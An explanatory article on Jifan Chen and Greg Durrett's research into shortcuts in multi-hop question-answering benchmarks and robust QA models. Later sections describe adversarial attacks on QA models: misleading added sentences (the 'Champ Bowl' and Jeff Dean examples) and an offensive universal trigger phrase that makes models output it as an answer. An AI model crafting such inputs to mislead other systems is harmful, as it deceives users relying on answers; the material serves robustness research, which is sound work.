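# Jifan Chen and Greg Durrett on dataset shortcuts and robustness in question answering

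## Question-answering tests and how models can pass them by shortcuts

Question answering is a branch of natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. It builds programs that answer questions put in ordinary words. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, fixed collections of questions with known answers. A high score is supposed to show that a system has some ability, such as finding a fact in a text or combining two facts. Jifan Chen and Greg Durrett, then both at the University of Texas at Austin, examined whether this holds in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019). They reported that models could often answer questions meant to require combining several facts without combining any. Their later work tried to build systems whose answers a person can check against the text.

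Chen came to Austin in 2017 from Fudan University in Shanghai and finished his PhD in 2023 under Durrett and Eunsol Choi, with the dissertation *Building Robust and Modular Question Answering Systems*. He is now an applied scientist in Amazon's AWS AI lab. Chen lists the detection of shortcuts among his favourite PhD work on his web page. Durrett taught at Austin from 2017 to 2025 and is now an associate professor of computer science and data science at New York University.

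### Passages, questions and scores

A reading-comprehension test for a machine looks much like one for a schoolchild. It consists of a passage and a question, and the machine has to give the answer that the passage supports. The best-known dataset of such tests is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and to highlight each answer in the paragraph, which gave them 107,785 questions. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity".

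SQuAD uses span-based question answering, in which the answer is a stretch of words picked from the passage. A passage of 100 words contains 5,050 possible spans, one for every choice of first and last word, so a blind guess is almost never right. In multiple-choice question answering, the system picks from a given list of candidates, so with ten candidates a blind guess is right one time in ten. The list itself also helps, because the system can rule out candidates that are the wrong kind of thing.

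Scoring a multiple-choice test is simple: accuracy is the share of questions a system gets right. For spans there are two usual measures, and both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of answers that agree word for word with a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for overlap. Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a case in which one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Take the shorter version as the prediction and the longer as the reference. Exact match is 0. For F1, the reference has four words once "the" is gone, and the prediction has two, both of them in the reference. So:

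- precision (the share of predicted words that are in the reference) = 2/2 = 1
- recall (the share of reference words that are in the prediction) = 2/4 = 0.5
- F1 = 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67, or 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100

The score for a whole dataset is the average over its questions. If a question has several reference answers, its F1 is the highest score against any of them. On the first version of SQuAD, people scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues attributed most of the shortfall to people including or leaving out inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

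### Multi-hop datasets and the models of the time

Most SQuAD questions can be answered from one sentence of the passage. When Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 of them by hand, 13.6% required more than one. Researchers who wanted a harder test turned to multi-hop questions, which are meant to require combining facts from two or more places in the text.

In a standard example, the question is what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One document identifies Shirley Temple as the actress but has nothing on government. Another, on Temple's life, includes her posts as an ambassador and as Chief of Protocol of the United States but doesn't mention Corliss Archer. The reader needs one hop to get from the film to Temple and another to get from Temple to the post.

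The example comes from HotpotQA, a span-based dataset of about 113,000 questions. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built it by finding Wikipedia articles whose opening paragraph links to another article, then asking crowd workers to write a question that needed both opening paragraphs. Yang and colleagues call the link between the two a bridge entity, which in this example is Shirley Temple. For roughly a quarter of the questions, workers instead compared two similar things, for instance whether two rock bands come from the same country, and some of these questions have yes-or-no answers. Workers also marked the sentences they had relied on.

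In the main version of the test, the system gets the two original paragraphs shuffled among eight others found by a keyword search. These distractors can be fairly relevant to the question. *Conditional Self-Attention for Query-based Summarization* (2020) reproduces some of the text for the Corliss Archer question, including sentences about the British offices of Lord High Treasurer and Secretary of State for Constitutional Affairs, so a system that merely looks for a government position will find several. The text also includes a sentence about *A Kiss for Corliss*, a 1949 sequel that starred Temple too. In *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains*, Chen, Lin and Durrett (2019) count the sequel as a second, weaker route to the answer, since the reader has to infer that Temple played the same part in the first film.

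Yang and colleagues knew that some HotpotQA questions would not require both paragraphs. They put 18,089 questions, mostly answerable from one paragraph, into an easy portion of the training data, and kept for testing only questions that their own model had failed to answer with confidence. In a sample of 100 test and development questions, they judged that a careful person would need only one of the two paragraphs for about 6%. Chen and Durrett's 2019 experiments indicated that a program could answer a far larger share without needing both. HotpotQA still looked hard at first, since the best model of Yang and colleagues scored an F1 of 59.0 when given the ten paragraphs, while crowd workers scored 91.4 on a sample of 1,000 questions.

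The other relevant dataset, WikiHop, is multiple-choice and has over 40,000 training questions. Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017) assembled it automatically, as they describe in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*. They started from Wikidata, a database of three-part facts such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, India), and removed the last part to make a query. If the Wikipedia article on the gardens stated the answer, they discarded the query. Otherwise, a program followed links from that article to others, along chains of up to three documents, and collected every country it found as a candidate answer. The article on the gardens mentions Mumbai and the Arabian Sea. The Mumbai article names India, and the Arabian Sea article names India, Pakistan, Iran and Somalia. Each query has about 20 candidates and 14 documents on average.

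Chen and Durrett describe annotators as following the links, but Welbl and colleagues report that people only checked samples afterwards. Where annotators agreed that the text supported or probably supported the answer, they marked 44.1% of the items as needing only one document. That document often contained a strong hint, such as the phrase "Polish footballer" when the query asked for a man's country of citizenship.

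Researchers still use both datasets. *KGCaRe* (2026) evaluates systems on 500 HotpotQA questions, and *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) uses WikiHop. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reuses the Corliss Archer question, posing it in Chinese with one document in French and the other in Arabic.

The first models tested this way were of two main kinds. *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) introduced BiDAF, a neural network that computes how similar each word of the passage is to each word of the question. It uses these similarities to find the question words relevant to each passage word and the passage words relevant to the question, then picks the most likely start and end for the answer. A single BiDAF model scored an F1 of 77.3 on SQuAD.

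Two years later, in *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network to fill in missing words in a huge quantity of books and Wikipedia text. They then fine-tuned it, training it a little further on the questions of a single dataset. Their best combination of BERT models scored 93.2 on SQuAD (version 1.1), above the recorded human score of 91.2.

### Answering from the words "what degree"

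A model that scores higher than humans on a question-answering dataset may have used shortcuts, which are patterns in the dataset that let a model answer correctly without the ability the dataset's makers wanted to test. Shortcuts are also called "dataset artifacts" or "spurious correlations."

In *Dataset Bias and Spurious Correlations*, a 2024 lecture to students at Austin, Durrett uses a passage about Martin Luther. It says that Luther received his doctorate of theology on October 19, 1512, joined the senate of the theological faculty at Wittenberg two days later, and spent the rest of his career there. The question asks what degree Martin Luther received on October 19, 1512. A proper reader would connect "Martin Luther" in the question with "Luther" in the passage and match the dates to find the doctorate. But the passage names only one degree, so a model can answer from the words "what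 degree" and ignore Luther and the date. Questions that begin with "where" are nearly as easy, because the passage mentions only a couple of places.

Training adjusts a model when its answers are wrong. If the model already gets the right answer by looking for a degree, there is no error to correct, so training doesn't push it to learn to match names and dates. Looking for a degree is reasonable, and a person would do it too, but a model that has learned only this cue can fail when a passage describes two people with two degrees.

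While building the WikiHop dataset, Welbl and colleagues noticed that if the article on London was among the documents, the answer was likely to be the United Kingdom, whatever the query. They wrote a rule that ignored the query and chose the candidate that had most often been correct alongside one of the documents present. It scored 74.6%. They then removed every item containing a document and a candidate that had been correct alongside it more than 20 times. This cut the training set from 527,773 items to 43,738 and the rule's score to 36.7%. Even after this filtering, always giving the most common answer for the type of query scored 38.8%.

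### Why the usual test set doesn't show it

The standard safeguard in machine learning is to hold some data back for testing. Rajpurkar and colleagues split their articles at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing, so no model could do well on the test just by memorising paragraphs. But the split doesn't guard against shortcuts, because the same sort of worker wrote the held-out questions, following the same instructions and using the same encyclopedia. Whatever habits made the training questions easy are therefore in the test questions as well.

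Suppose that 95 of every 100 "what degree" questions come with a passage that names only one degree. If the data is split randomly, the test set will have about the same proportion. A model that only looks for a degree will get those 95 right, and perhaps a couple of the others by luck. A model that matches names and dates but makes occasional mistakes might also get about 95 right, in which case the test score wouldn't distinguish the two models.

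*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates shortcut learning with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network trained on these images did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like. (Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for the rule that the network learns, rather than for the pattern in the data.) Shape and position give the same answer on every image with the original layout, so only test data in which they give different answers can show which rule the network learned. For question answering, Robin Jia and Percy Liang had produced such data in 2017 by adding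 a misleading sentence to SQuAD passages.

Position was arguably a good rule for the data the network had. Geirhos and colleagues accept something like this when they say that which solution counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". This defense is weaker for a benchmark, because people read the score as evidence of an ability that they expect to carry over to other texts.

### Taking away the question or the passage

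An easy way to catch some shortcuts is to remove part of the input and measure how much the score drops. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) did this for several datasets from before the multi-hop period in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* They trained and tested models on passages paired with random questions, which left only the passage useful, and on questions paired with scrambled or random passages, which left only the question useful.

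| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, missing prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN news articles | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

All figures except SQuAD's are accuracies in percent. The models differ somewhat from row to row, so the figures are best compared within a row. In the Children's Book Test, a system reads 20 sentences of a story and chooses from ten candidates to fill in a word missing from the 21st. When the missing word was a preposition, the model without the story did slightly better than the one with it. In Who-did-What, where the missing word is a person's name in a news report, a model that never saw the real question got more than half right. In bAbI, a set of artificial puzzles, a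 model given only the passages scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks.

SQuAD held up well, and Kaushik and Lipton call it unusually carefully designed. They acknowledge that the result is partly due to the format, since a model that has to copy its answer from the passage can hardly do so without the passage. Their method would also not catch the Martin Luther shortcut, which needs two words of the question and one phrase of the passage and so fails when either is missing. A dataset full of such questions would appear sound under their test.

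## Do multi-hop questions need multi-hop reasoning?

Chen and Durrett tested a model that could not combine information from different sentences. Such a model should fail on questions that require facts from two sentences, yet it could find the sentence with the answer for more than half of the questions in WikiHop and HotpotQA. A high score on these datasets is therefore weak evidence of multi-hop reasoning.

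One HotpotQA question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. One document describes the Oberois as an Indian family famous for its involvement in hotels through The Oberoi Group, and a second describes The Oberoi Group as a hotel company with its head office in Delhi. A model is meant to connect the family to the group, then the group to Delhi. But the sentence about Delhi shares "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office" with the question, and Delhi is the only city in it, so a model can find the answer by matching words, without connecting the family to the group. Another document mentions head offices in Mountain View and Dubai, but they belong to a fibre technology company, so a model can rule them out using only the word "hotel".

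### A model that can't combine sentences

Chen and Durrett's sentence-factored model scores each sentence against the question separately. It doesn't have to produce the answer, only to pick a sentence that contains it. The simple version works as follows:

1. A recurrent network, which reads text word by word in both directions, turns the question into a list of numbers h_q and each sentence i into a list h_i.
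2. The score of sentence i is S_i = h_iᵀ W h_q, where W is a grid of weights learned in training. In other words, the model multiplies each number for the sentence by each number for the question, weights the products and adds them up.
3. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: p_i = exp(S_i) / Σ_j exp(S_j). For example, scores of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.
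4. The model picks the most probable sentence and gets credit if the answer appears in it.

Training raises the total probability of the sentences that contain the answer. The model scores each sentence separately before the softmax converts the scores to probabilities, so the sentence about the Oberoi family cannot affect the score of the sentence about Delhi. A stronger version, factored BiDAF, adds BiDAF's word-by-word matching between the question and each sentence, but still processes each sentence separately.

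| How the sentence is chosen | WikiHop | HotpotQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.5 | 5.4 | 22.1 |
| By the simple factored model | 60.9 | 45.4 | 70.0 |
| By factored BiDAF | 66.1 | 57.2 | 88.0 |

The figures are the percentages of questions for which the chosen sentence contained the answer. SQuAD is included for comparison because few of its questions need a second sentence. Its passages are also much shorter, as the random scores show, so multi-hop questions don't explain all of the gap between SQuAD and the other two datasets.

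Finding the sentence that contains the answer is easier than answering the question. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that some HotpotQA sentences contain several plausible answers and that a reader needs other sentences to choose between them, though they think such cases are a minority. The scoring is lenient in another way, because if the answer is "India", a sentence that mentions India for an unrelated reason counts as correct.

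Chen and Durrett also compared factored BiDAF's 57.2 with the score of BiDAF++, an improved BiDAF that reads the whole passage, and suggested that BiDAF++ might be doing no more than single-sentence reasoning. But the BiDAF++ score was an F1 of 56.5 for the answer itself, which is a different and harder measure. The slides for their conference talk give a fairer comparison, in which a sentence-factored model that had to give the answer scored an F1 of 50.8 on HotpotQA, about 87% of BiDAF++'s 58.7. The best system on the same chart scored 69.7, which leaves more room for multi-hop reasoning, although a better single-sentence model might also have closed some of that gap.

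### Answering without the documents

The no-context baseline uses the question and the candidate answers but not the passage. It works like the simple factored model, with candidates in place of sentences. On WikiHop it chose the right candidate 59.7% of the time. Three published systems that used the documents scored 56.0%, 62.8% and 64.8%.

One likely reason is that many candidates are the wrong kind of answer. For a query about the employer of someone called Navarro, the National Autonomous University of Mexico was the only candidate that could employ anybody. The result applies to the ordinary version of WikiHop. Chen and Durrett didn't test the masked version, which removes this clue by replacing the candidates' names with arbitrary codes.

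Chen and Durrett converted each dataset to the other's format to find out how much the list of candidate answers mattered. They made HotpotQA multiple choice by offering the correct answer alongside nine entities picked at random from the documents. For WikiHop, they joined the documents and trained models to pick out the first appearance of the answer. They tested BiDAF++ and a memory network, which processes the text several times and updates its representation of the question after each pass. The table shows accuracy in the multiple-choice format.

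| Model | HotpotQA, ten options | WikiHop |
|---|---|---|
| No-context baseline | 68.0 | 59.7 |
| Memory network | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| BiDAF++ | 70.0 | 61.3 |
| BiDAF++ trained on spans | 76.0 | 59.9 |

Reading the documents raised BiDAF++'s score on multiple-choice HotpotQA by only two points. The full BiDAF++ and memory network models also look equally good in this format, but in the span format BiDAF++ scored an F1 of 56.5 and the memory network only 26.1.

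For the bottom row, Chen and Durrett trained BiDAF++ to pick spans and used the options only at test time, to filter its predictions. It scored six points higher on HotpotQA than the same model trained on options. A model trained on options may learn to match questions to candidates, while one trained on spans has to find the answer in the text. There was no such gain on WikiHop, perhaps because the first appearance of an answer is often unrelated to the query.

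Adding more options, up to 50, made the test harder for every model, but BiDAF++ never led the no-context baseline by more than 3.8 points. However, the options were weak. For the Oberoi question, the slides list three cities (Delhi, Mountain View and Dubai) with the family, the group, the fibre company, the US and the Middle East, so anyone who knows that the answer is a city can rule out five of the eight. A careful test writer would have offered eight cities, and Chen and Durrett accept that a well-constructed test might be harder. The 68.0% is stronger evidence against using random options than against multiple choice in general.

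They made three recommendations to researchers working on multi-hop reasoning:

- Prefer models trained on spans.
- If a dataset is multiple-choice, run a no-context baseline on it.
- When building a multi-hop dataset, test it with a sentence-factored model.

### Do models take the shortcut?

The factored model solved these questions by matching words, but this doesn't prove that BiDAF++ did the same, since it could in principle have combined facts. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019) tested this more directly in *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?* They trained and tested models on HotpotQA with only the passage that contained the answer, then with the other needed passage placed before it. A model that reasons from one passage to the other should do much better with both, but BERT's F1 rose only from 77.9 to 79.2.

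The first passage held useful information that the standard models mostly failed to use. When Wang and colleagues added a component that matches the answer passage against both the question and the first passage, BERT reached 80.8. The same component raised a weaker model from 70.0 to 74.3, but that model gained almost nothing when they gave it the answer passage twice. The gains would have been small in any case, since many of the questions don't need the first passage.

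The opposite inference isn't safe either, because a dataset can still contain shortcuts when a model that sees only part of each example does poorly on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* using SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence so that the two words together gave away the label but neither did alone. A model that sees both sentences can then label every pair correctly without understanding them, even though a model that sees only one can't benefit from the codes.

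The original SNLI had a milder problem of this sort. A BERT model that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised its accuracy to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the items that had seemed to need the whole input. In one case, adding "camera" was enough for the model to conclude that a boy wasn't crying, presumably because people in the training data smile at cameras. A dataset that passes Chen and Durrett's tests might also contain shortcuts that nobody has thought to test for.

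### People with a paragraph missing

Min, Wallace and colleagues got a similar result with a stronger model in a parallel study, *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019). Their BERT model reads each of the ten HotpotQA paragraphs separately and returns the answer from the paragraph it rates most likely to contain one. Its answer F1 was 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best published system at the time. Both scores use the same measure, so the objection about mismatched measures doesn't apply. The model still scored 52.1 when Min and colleagues cut each question down to five words, starting from the question word.

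They also tested graduate students on 200 of the questions that link two paragraphs through a bridge entity. With all ten paragraphs, the students scored an F1 of 87.4. A different group, who didn't get one of the two needed paragraphs, scored 82.1. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 such questions by hand:

- 27 needed both paragraphs.
- 35 had weak distractors. The Corliss Archer question is one of these: its paragraphs mention several government posts, but only one actress who held any.
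- 26 contained redundant conditions. One of them asks for the industrialist who founded Kaiser Ventures and became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder, so a reader can ignore the shipbuilding.
- 8 were single-hop questions to begin with, and the remaining 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

HotpotQA's creators estimated that only about 6% of its questions needed just one paragraph, probably because they applied a stricter standard. A reader needs both paragraphs to be sure that the woman in question played Corliss Archer, but can give the right answer after reading only one. HotpotQA's answer score measures whether the answer is right, so the relevant standard for interpreting it is the looser one, whether one paragraph is enough to answer correctly.

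Min and colleagues tested whether stronger distractors would fix the problem by replacing the weak ones with the paragraphs most likely to mislead their model. Its F1 fell to 46.8, but rose to 60.1 after retraining on questions with distractors of this kind. When the model had to search all of Wikipedia, its F1 fell to 38.4, largely because the search failed to find the right paragraphs.

### Building a dataset that blocks shortcuts

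Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, tried to remove the shortcuts while building the dataset. They consider a model that answers each hop correctly with probability p. If the hops are independent, its probability of answering all k hops correctly is at most p^k. Suppose it can also answer the last hop without the earlier ones, with probability r. The shortcut works better than multi-hop reasoning whenever r is larger than p^k, and p^k shrinks as questions get longer. At p = 0.9, p^k is 81% for two hops and 66% for four. A dataset therefore needs a very low r for multi-hop reasoning to work better than the shortcut.

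They took single-hop questions from five existing datasets and paired them where the answer to one appeared in the other. For instance, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) pairs with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). They then deleted the connecting name from the second question and tested whether trained models could still answer it. They discarded the question if the models came close enough to the right answer. Only 26.5% of the second questions remained. Crowd workers turned the remaining combinations into 24,814 questions of two to four hops.

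Trivedi and colleagues compared the result with equal-sized training samples of HotpotQA:

| Restricted model (F1) | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph only | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Question only | 19.6 | 4.6 |
| Paragraphs only | 18.4 | 3.4 |

Without the filter, the single-paragraph model would have scored 59.2. The split between training and test data mattered even more. Trivedi and colleagues made sure that no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph from training appeared in the test data. With an ordinary random split, the single-paragraph model scored 85.1, and a model that wasn't given the question scored 69.5.

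MuSiQue is clearly better protected against shortcuts than HotpotQA, but the single-paragraph model still got nearly two-thirds of the best full model's score of 49.8. A stricter version of MuSiQue pairs each question with a second set of paragraphs that lacks a needed fact, and gives credit only if the model detects that the fact is missing. The single-paragraph model scored 2.3 there.

### Answering from the options alone

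Multiple choice remained popular for testing large language models, and the tests still had shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) went further than the no-context baseline by training a small language model on the options alone, without the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with ten options per question, and 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Without the training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro, so much of its success there came from learning patterns in how the wrong options were written, many of them by a language model.

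Chandak and colleagues note that a model that sees the question may not use these patterns. But *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), a study of 27 language models on 15 benchmarks, found that large models did significantly better when they could reason after seeing the answer options than when they had to write their own answers. Chandak and colleagues recommend dropping the options and having a second model compare each written answer with a reference. This is close to Chen and Durrett's advice to prefer spans, adapted to models that write freely.

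But success from the options alone isn't always a sign of a bad test. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the options and read samples of the reasoning some of them wrote. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, models recalled facts about the options or tried to infer the missing question. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if its answer was right, and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong.

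Reconstructing a science question takes some knowledge of science, so Balepur and colleagues have a fair point about tests of knowledge. Their defense is weaker for reading comprehension, because a model that never saw the passage hasn't shown that it can read it.

### Language models that already know the answer

In 2019, a no-context model could learn shortcuts only from the dataset's own training questions. Large language models have also been trained on much of the web, including Wikipedia, the source of HotpotQA's paragraphs. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave models questions without the passages or answer options. GPT-4o's answers matched the reference exactly for 41% of HotpotQA questions and 27% of MuSiQue questions. Except on yes-or-no questions, lucky guesses can't explain much of this, so the models were mostly drawing on memorized facts.

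Fang and colleagues treat correct answers without the passage as leakage of the benchmarks into training data. But a model could know that Shirley Temple was Chief of Protocol without ever having seen the HotpotQA question. It might combine two remembered facts, which would be multi-hop reasoning without a passage. Or it may have seen the subject and the answer together so often that it skips the step between them. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) explains how to exclude such cases from a test, and *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that performance drops by nearly a factor of three without these direct associations. So if a model answers a question correctly without the passage, the question doesn't test reading, but the model may or may not have reasoned.

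Some benchmark makers now routinely run the no-context test. For *RECON* (2026), a benchmark on combining facts across long texts, three language models first tried all 1,604 questions without the texts. The makers dropped the 190 questions that at least two models got right.

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, revisited Chen and Durrett's question with three models from 2026: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. For each question a model had answered correctly, they removed one needed piece of evidence and asked again. The models then failed to answer correctly only 16.6% of the time on HotpotQA and 27.4% on MuSiQue. Removing a similar amount of irrelevant text made almost no difference to accuracy.

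They then rewrote 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names and added complete false trails. In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript on display at one museum and his nephew wrote another on display elsewhere, so a model has to get the family relationship right. On the new questions, removing a piece of evidence prevented the right answer 94.4% of the time. In an experiment with 73 questions, the rewritten evidence and invented names raised the figure from 23.3% to 57.9%, and the false trails raised it to 91.3%. Remembered facts and weak distractors both seem to have let models skip steps.

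The three models nonetheless answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the rewritten questions correctly when all the evidence was there. On the 73-question sample, their average accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 82.8%, while the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 71.2% to 16.4%. Recent models can evidently combine facts when a question requires it, though the older benchmarks seldom do. Tao and colleagues caution that removing evidence shows whether a correct answer depends on it, but not how a model used it internally. *Omanic* (2026) breaks each of its 967 four-hop questions into single steps with their own answers, so that researchers can see where a model went wrong.

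## Building systems whose answers rest on visible support

If a model can score well without combining facts, its score doesn't show whether a given answer is well supported. Chen and Durrett later built models that display the evidence behind each answer. The first, from 2019, selects a few sentences from the documents and passes only those to a separate model, which answers the question. A person can read the same sentences and judge whether they support the answer.

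Chen and colleagues trained the sentence picker on example chains of sentences generated by a program. The program linked sentences that mentioned the same entity or stood in the same paragraph, then searched for routes from the question to a sentence containing the answer. The trained model picks one sentence at a time, and each choice depends on the ones before it. On HotpotQA, its top chain averaged two sentences and contained the answer for 76.3% of questions.

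There was only modest evidence that the model needed the links between sentences in its chains, even though the chains looked like multi-hop reasoning. When it encoded each sentence without the rest of its paragraph, the final F1 fell by only about five points, from 65.5 to 60.2. The order of the chain mattered even less. A version that rated sentences separately and passed on the best ones as an unordered set scored 68.3 on HotpotQA, compared with 69.7 for the chains. The difference was 1.7 points on a harder subset of HotpotQA and 0.3 on WikiHop. In one failure, the model went straight to a sentence with the answer because of shared words and left out the sentence that would have justified it, though a reader could see from the chain that a step was missing.

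### Sentences added to mislead

Chen and Durrett tested their next model on a harder version of SQuAD, which Jia and Liang (2017) built in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. Jia and Liang ended each passage with an added sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. For example, John Elway is the correct answer to a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. When the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added to the passage, a BiDAF system that had answered correctly changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

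A program wrote the first draft of each sentence. Given the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", took a fake answer of roughly the right type from a fixed list, and produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and threw out sentences that contradicted the real answer. The addSent version tries all the approved sentences on a model and keeps the most damaging one, while addOneSent picks one at random.

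With addSent, the average F1 of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop comes from taking the worst of several attempts, since people make occasional mistakes. With addOneSent, people still scored 89.2.

### Matching the question piece by piece

A model that picks Jeff Dean has matched "quarterback" and ignored the mismatch between Super Bowl and Champ Bowl. Chen and Durrett (2020), in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, designed a model that has to match every piece of the question to something in the passage. It works as follows:

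1. A program for semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom, splits the question and the passage into predicates (mostly verbs) and arguments (the phrases that go with them). In "The game was played on February 7, 2016", the predicate is "played" and the arguments are "the game" and "on February 7, 2016".
2. The model links each predicate to its arguments. It also links arguments that refer to the same thing, such as "Super Bowl 50" in one sentence and "the game" in another.
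3. BERT processes the question and passage together, and the model computes a list of numbers for each piece. The score for matching question piece q to passage piece c is the dot product S(q, c) = q · c. In other words, the model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.
4. An alignment a matches each question piece q_i to one passage piece c_{a_i}. Its total score is f(a) = Σ_i S(q_i, c_{a_i}).
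5. If two pieces are neighbours in the question, their matches must lie within three links of each other in the passage. This makes it harder to combine a name from one event with a date from another.
6. There are too many possible alignments to try them all, so the model uses beam search. It starts with the 20 best single matches, extends each with every permitted further match, and keeps the best 20 results. It repeats this until every question piece has a match.
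7. The passage piece matched to the question word, such as "what day", shows where the answer should be. An ordinary BERT question-answering model extracts the answer from that sentence.

SQuAD includes answers but not alignments, so Chen and Durrett built a target alignment a* for each training question. They matched the question word to the passage piece containing the known answer, and matched the other pieces by the share of words they had in common. If a question piece shared no words with the passage, the model filled in its own best match during training.

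The training loss for one question is:

max(0, max_a [f(a) + Ham(a, a*)] − f(a*))

Ham(a, a*) is the number of question pieces that alignment a matches differently from the target a*. The loss is zero only if the target outscores every alternative by at least one point per wrong match, so an alignment with two wrong matches has to score at least two points lower.

### How a bad match hides in a good total

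The paper's main example is a question about what day Super Bowl 50 was played. The passage gives the date as February 7, 2016, but an added sentence about a "Champ Bowl" contains the date August 18, 1991, and the standard BERT model outputs that date instead. The invented scores below illustrate how the alignment model can make the same mistake.

| Question piece | Correct match | Score | Misleading match | Score |
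|---|---|---|---|---|
| played | played | 5 | played | 8 |
| what day | on February 7, 2016 | 5 | on August 18, 1991 | 8 |
| Super Bowl 50 | Super Bowl 50 | 7 | Champ Bowl | 2 |
| Total | | 17 | | 18 |

The model chooses the misleading sentence because it copies the wording of the question, which earns two very high scores. These outweigh the low score for matching "Super Bowl 50" with "Champ Bowl". The model still gives the wrong date, but readers can see from the three scores which match caused the error. The ordinary BERT model gives the same wrong date without separate scores for each match.

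### Results against BERT

Chen and Durrett trained both models only on ordinary SQuAD, then tested them on the misleading sentences and on questions from other fields. All figures are F1 scores.

| Test | Sub-part alignment | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 84.5 | 87.8 |
| SQuAD, addSent items | 50.5 | 39.2 |
| SQuAD, addOneSent items | 62.8 | 52.6 |
| Natural Questions (real users' questions) | 61.5 | 59.4 |
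| NewsQA (news) | 48.1 | 48.5 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 53.4 | 52.4 |
| TextbookQA (school textbooks) | 38.4 | 25.3 |

The alignment model scored 3.3 points lower than BERT on ordinary SQuAD and 11.3 points higher on addSent. In the other fields, only the gain on textbooks was large. The joint search mattered less than the design suggests. A simpler version that matched each piece separately scored 46.8 on addSent, achieving about two-thirds of the full model's gain over BERT.

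Chen and Durrett also tested trigger phrases, short strings of words that an attacker can add to any passage. One, as Durrett told students in his 2024 lecture, is "why how because to kill american people". SQuAD models returned part of it as the answer to 10–50% of "why" questions. Across four question types, trigger phrases lowered the alignment model's F1 by 2.0 to 5.6 points and BERT's by 8.3 to 16.8. The phrases are ungrammatical, so their pieces probably match the question poorly.

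The table covers only questions that have a question word and that the role-labelling program could parse. For the full set, Chen and Durrett let BERT answer the rest. The combined system scored 65.8 on all of addSent, which includes questions without an added sentence, while BERT alone scored 61.8. On addOneSent, the scores were 72.8 and 70.4. The combined system therefore still improves on BERT across the full sets, but by much less than 11 points.

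The paper's comparison with other systems contains two slips. The paper reports that the alignment model had the smallest drop from ordinary SQuAD on both adversarial sets. It did on addSent, but on addOneSent it dropped 11.9 points, while KAR, an earlier system that uses general knowledge, dropped 11.2. The paper also lists BERT's score on ordinary SQuAD as 87.8 for both the parsable questions and the full set, but the drops printed for the full set imply 88.8.

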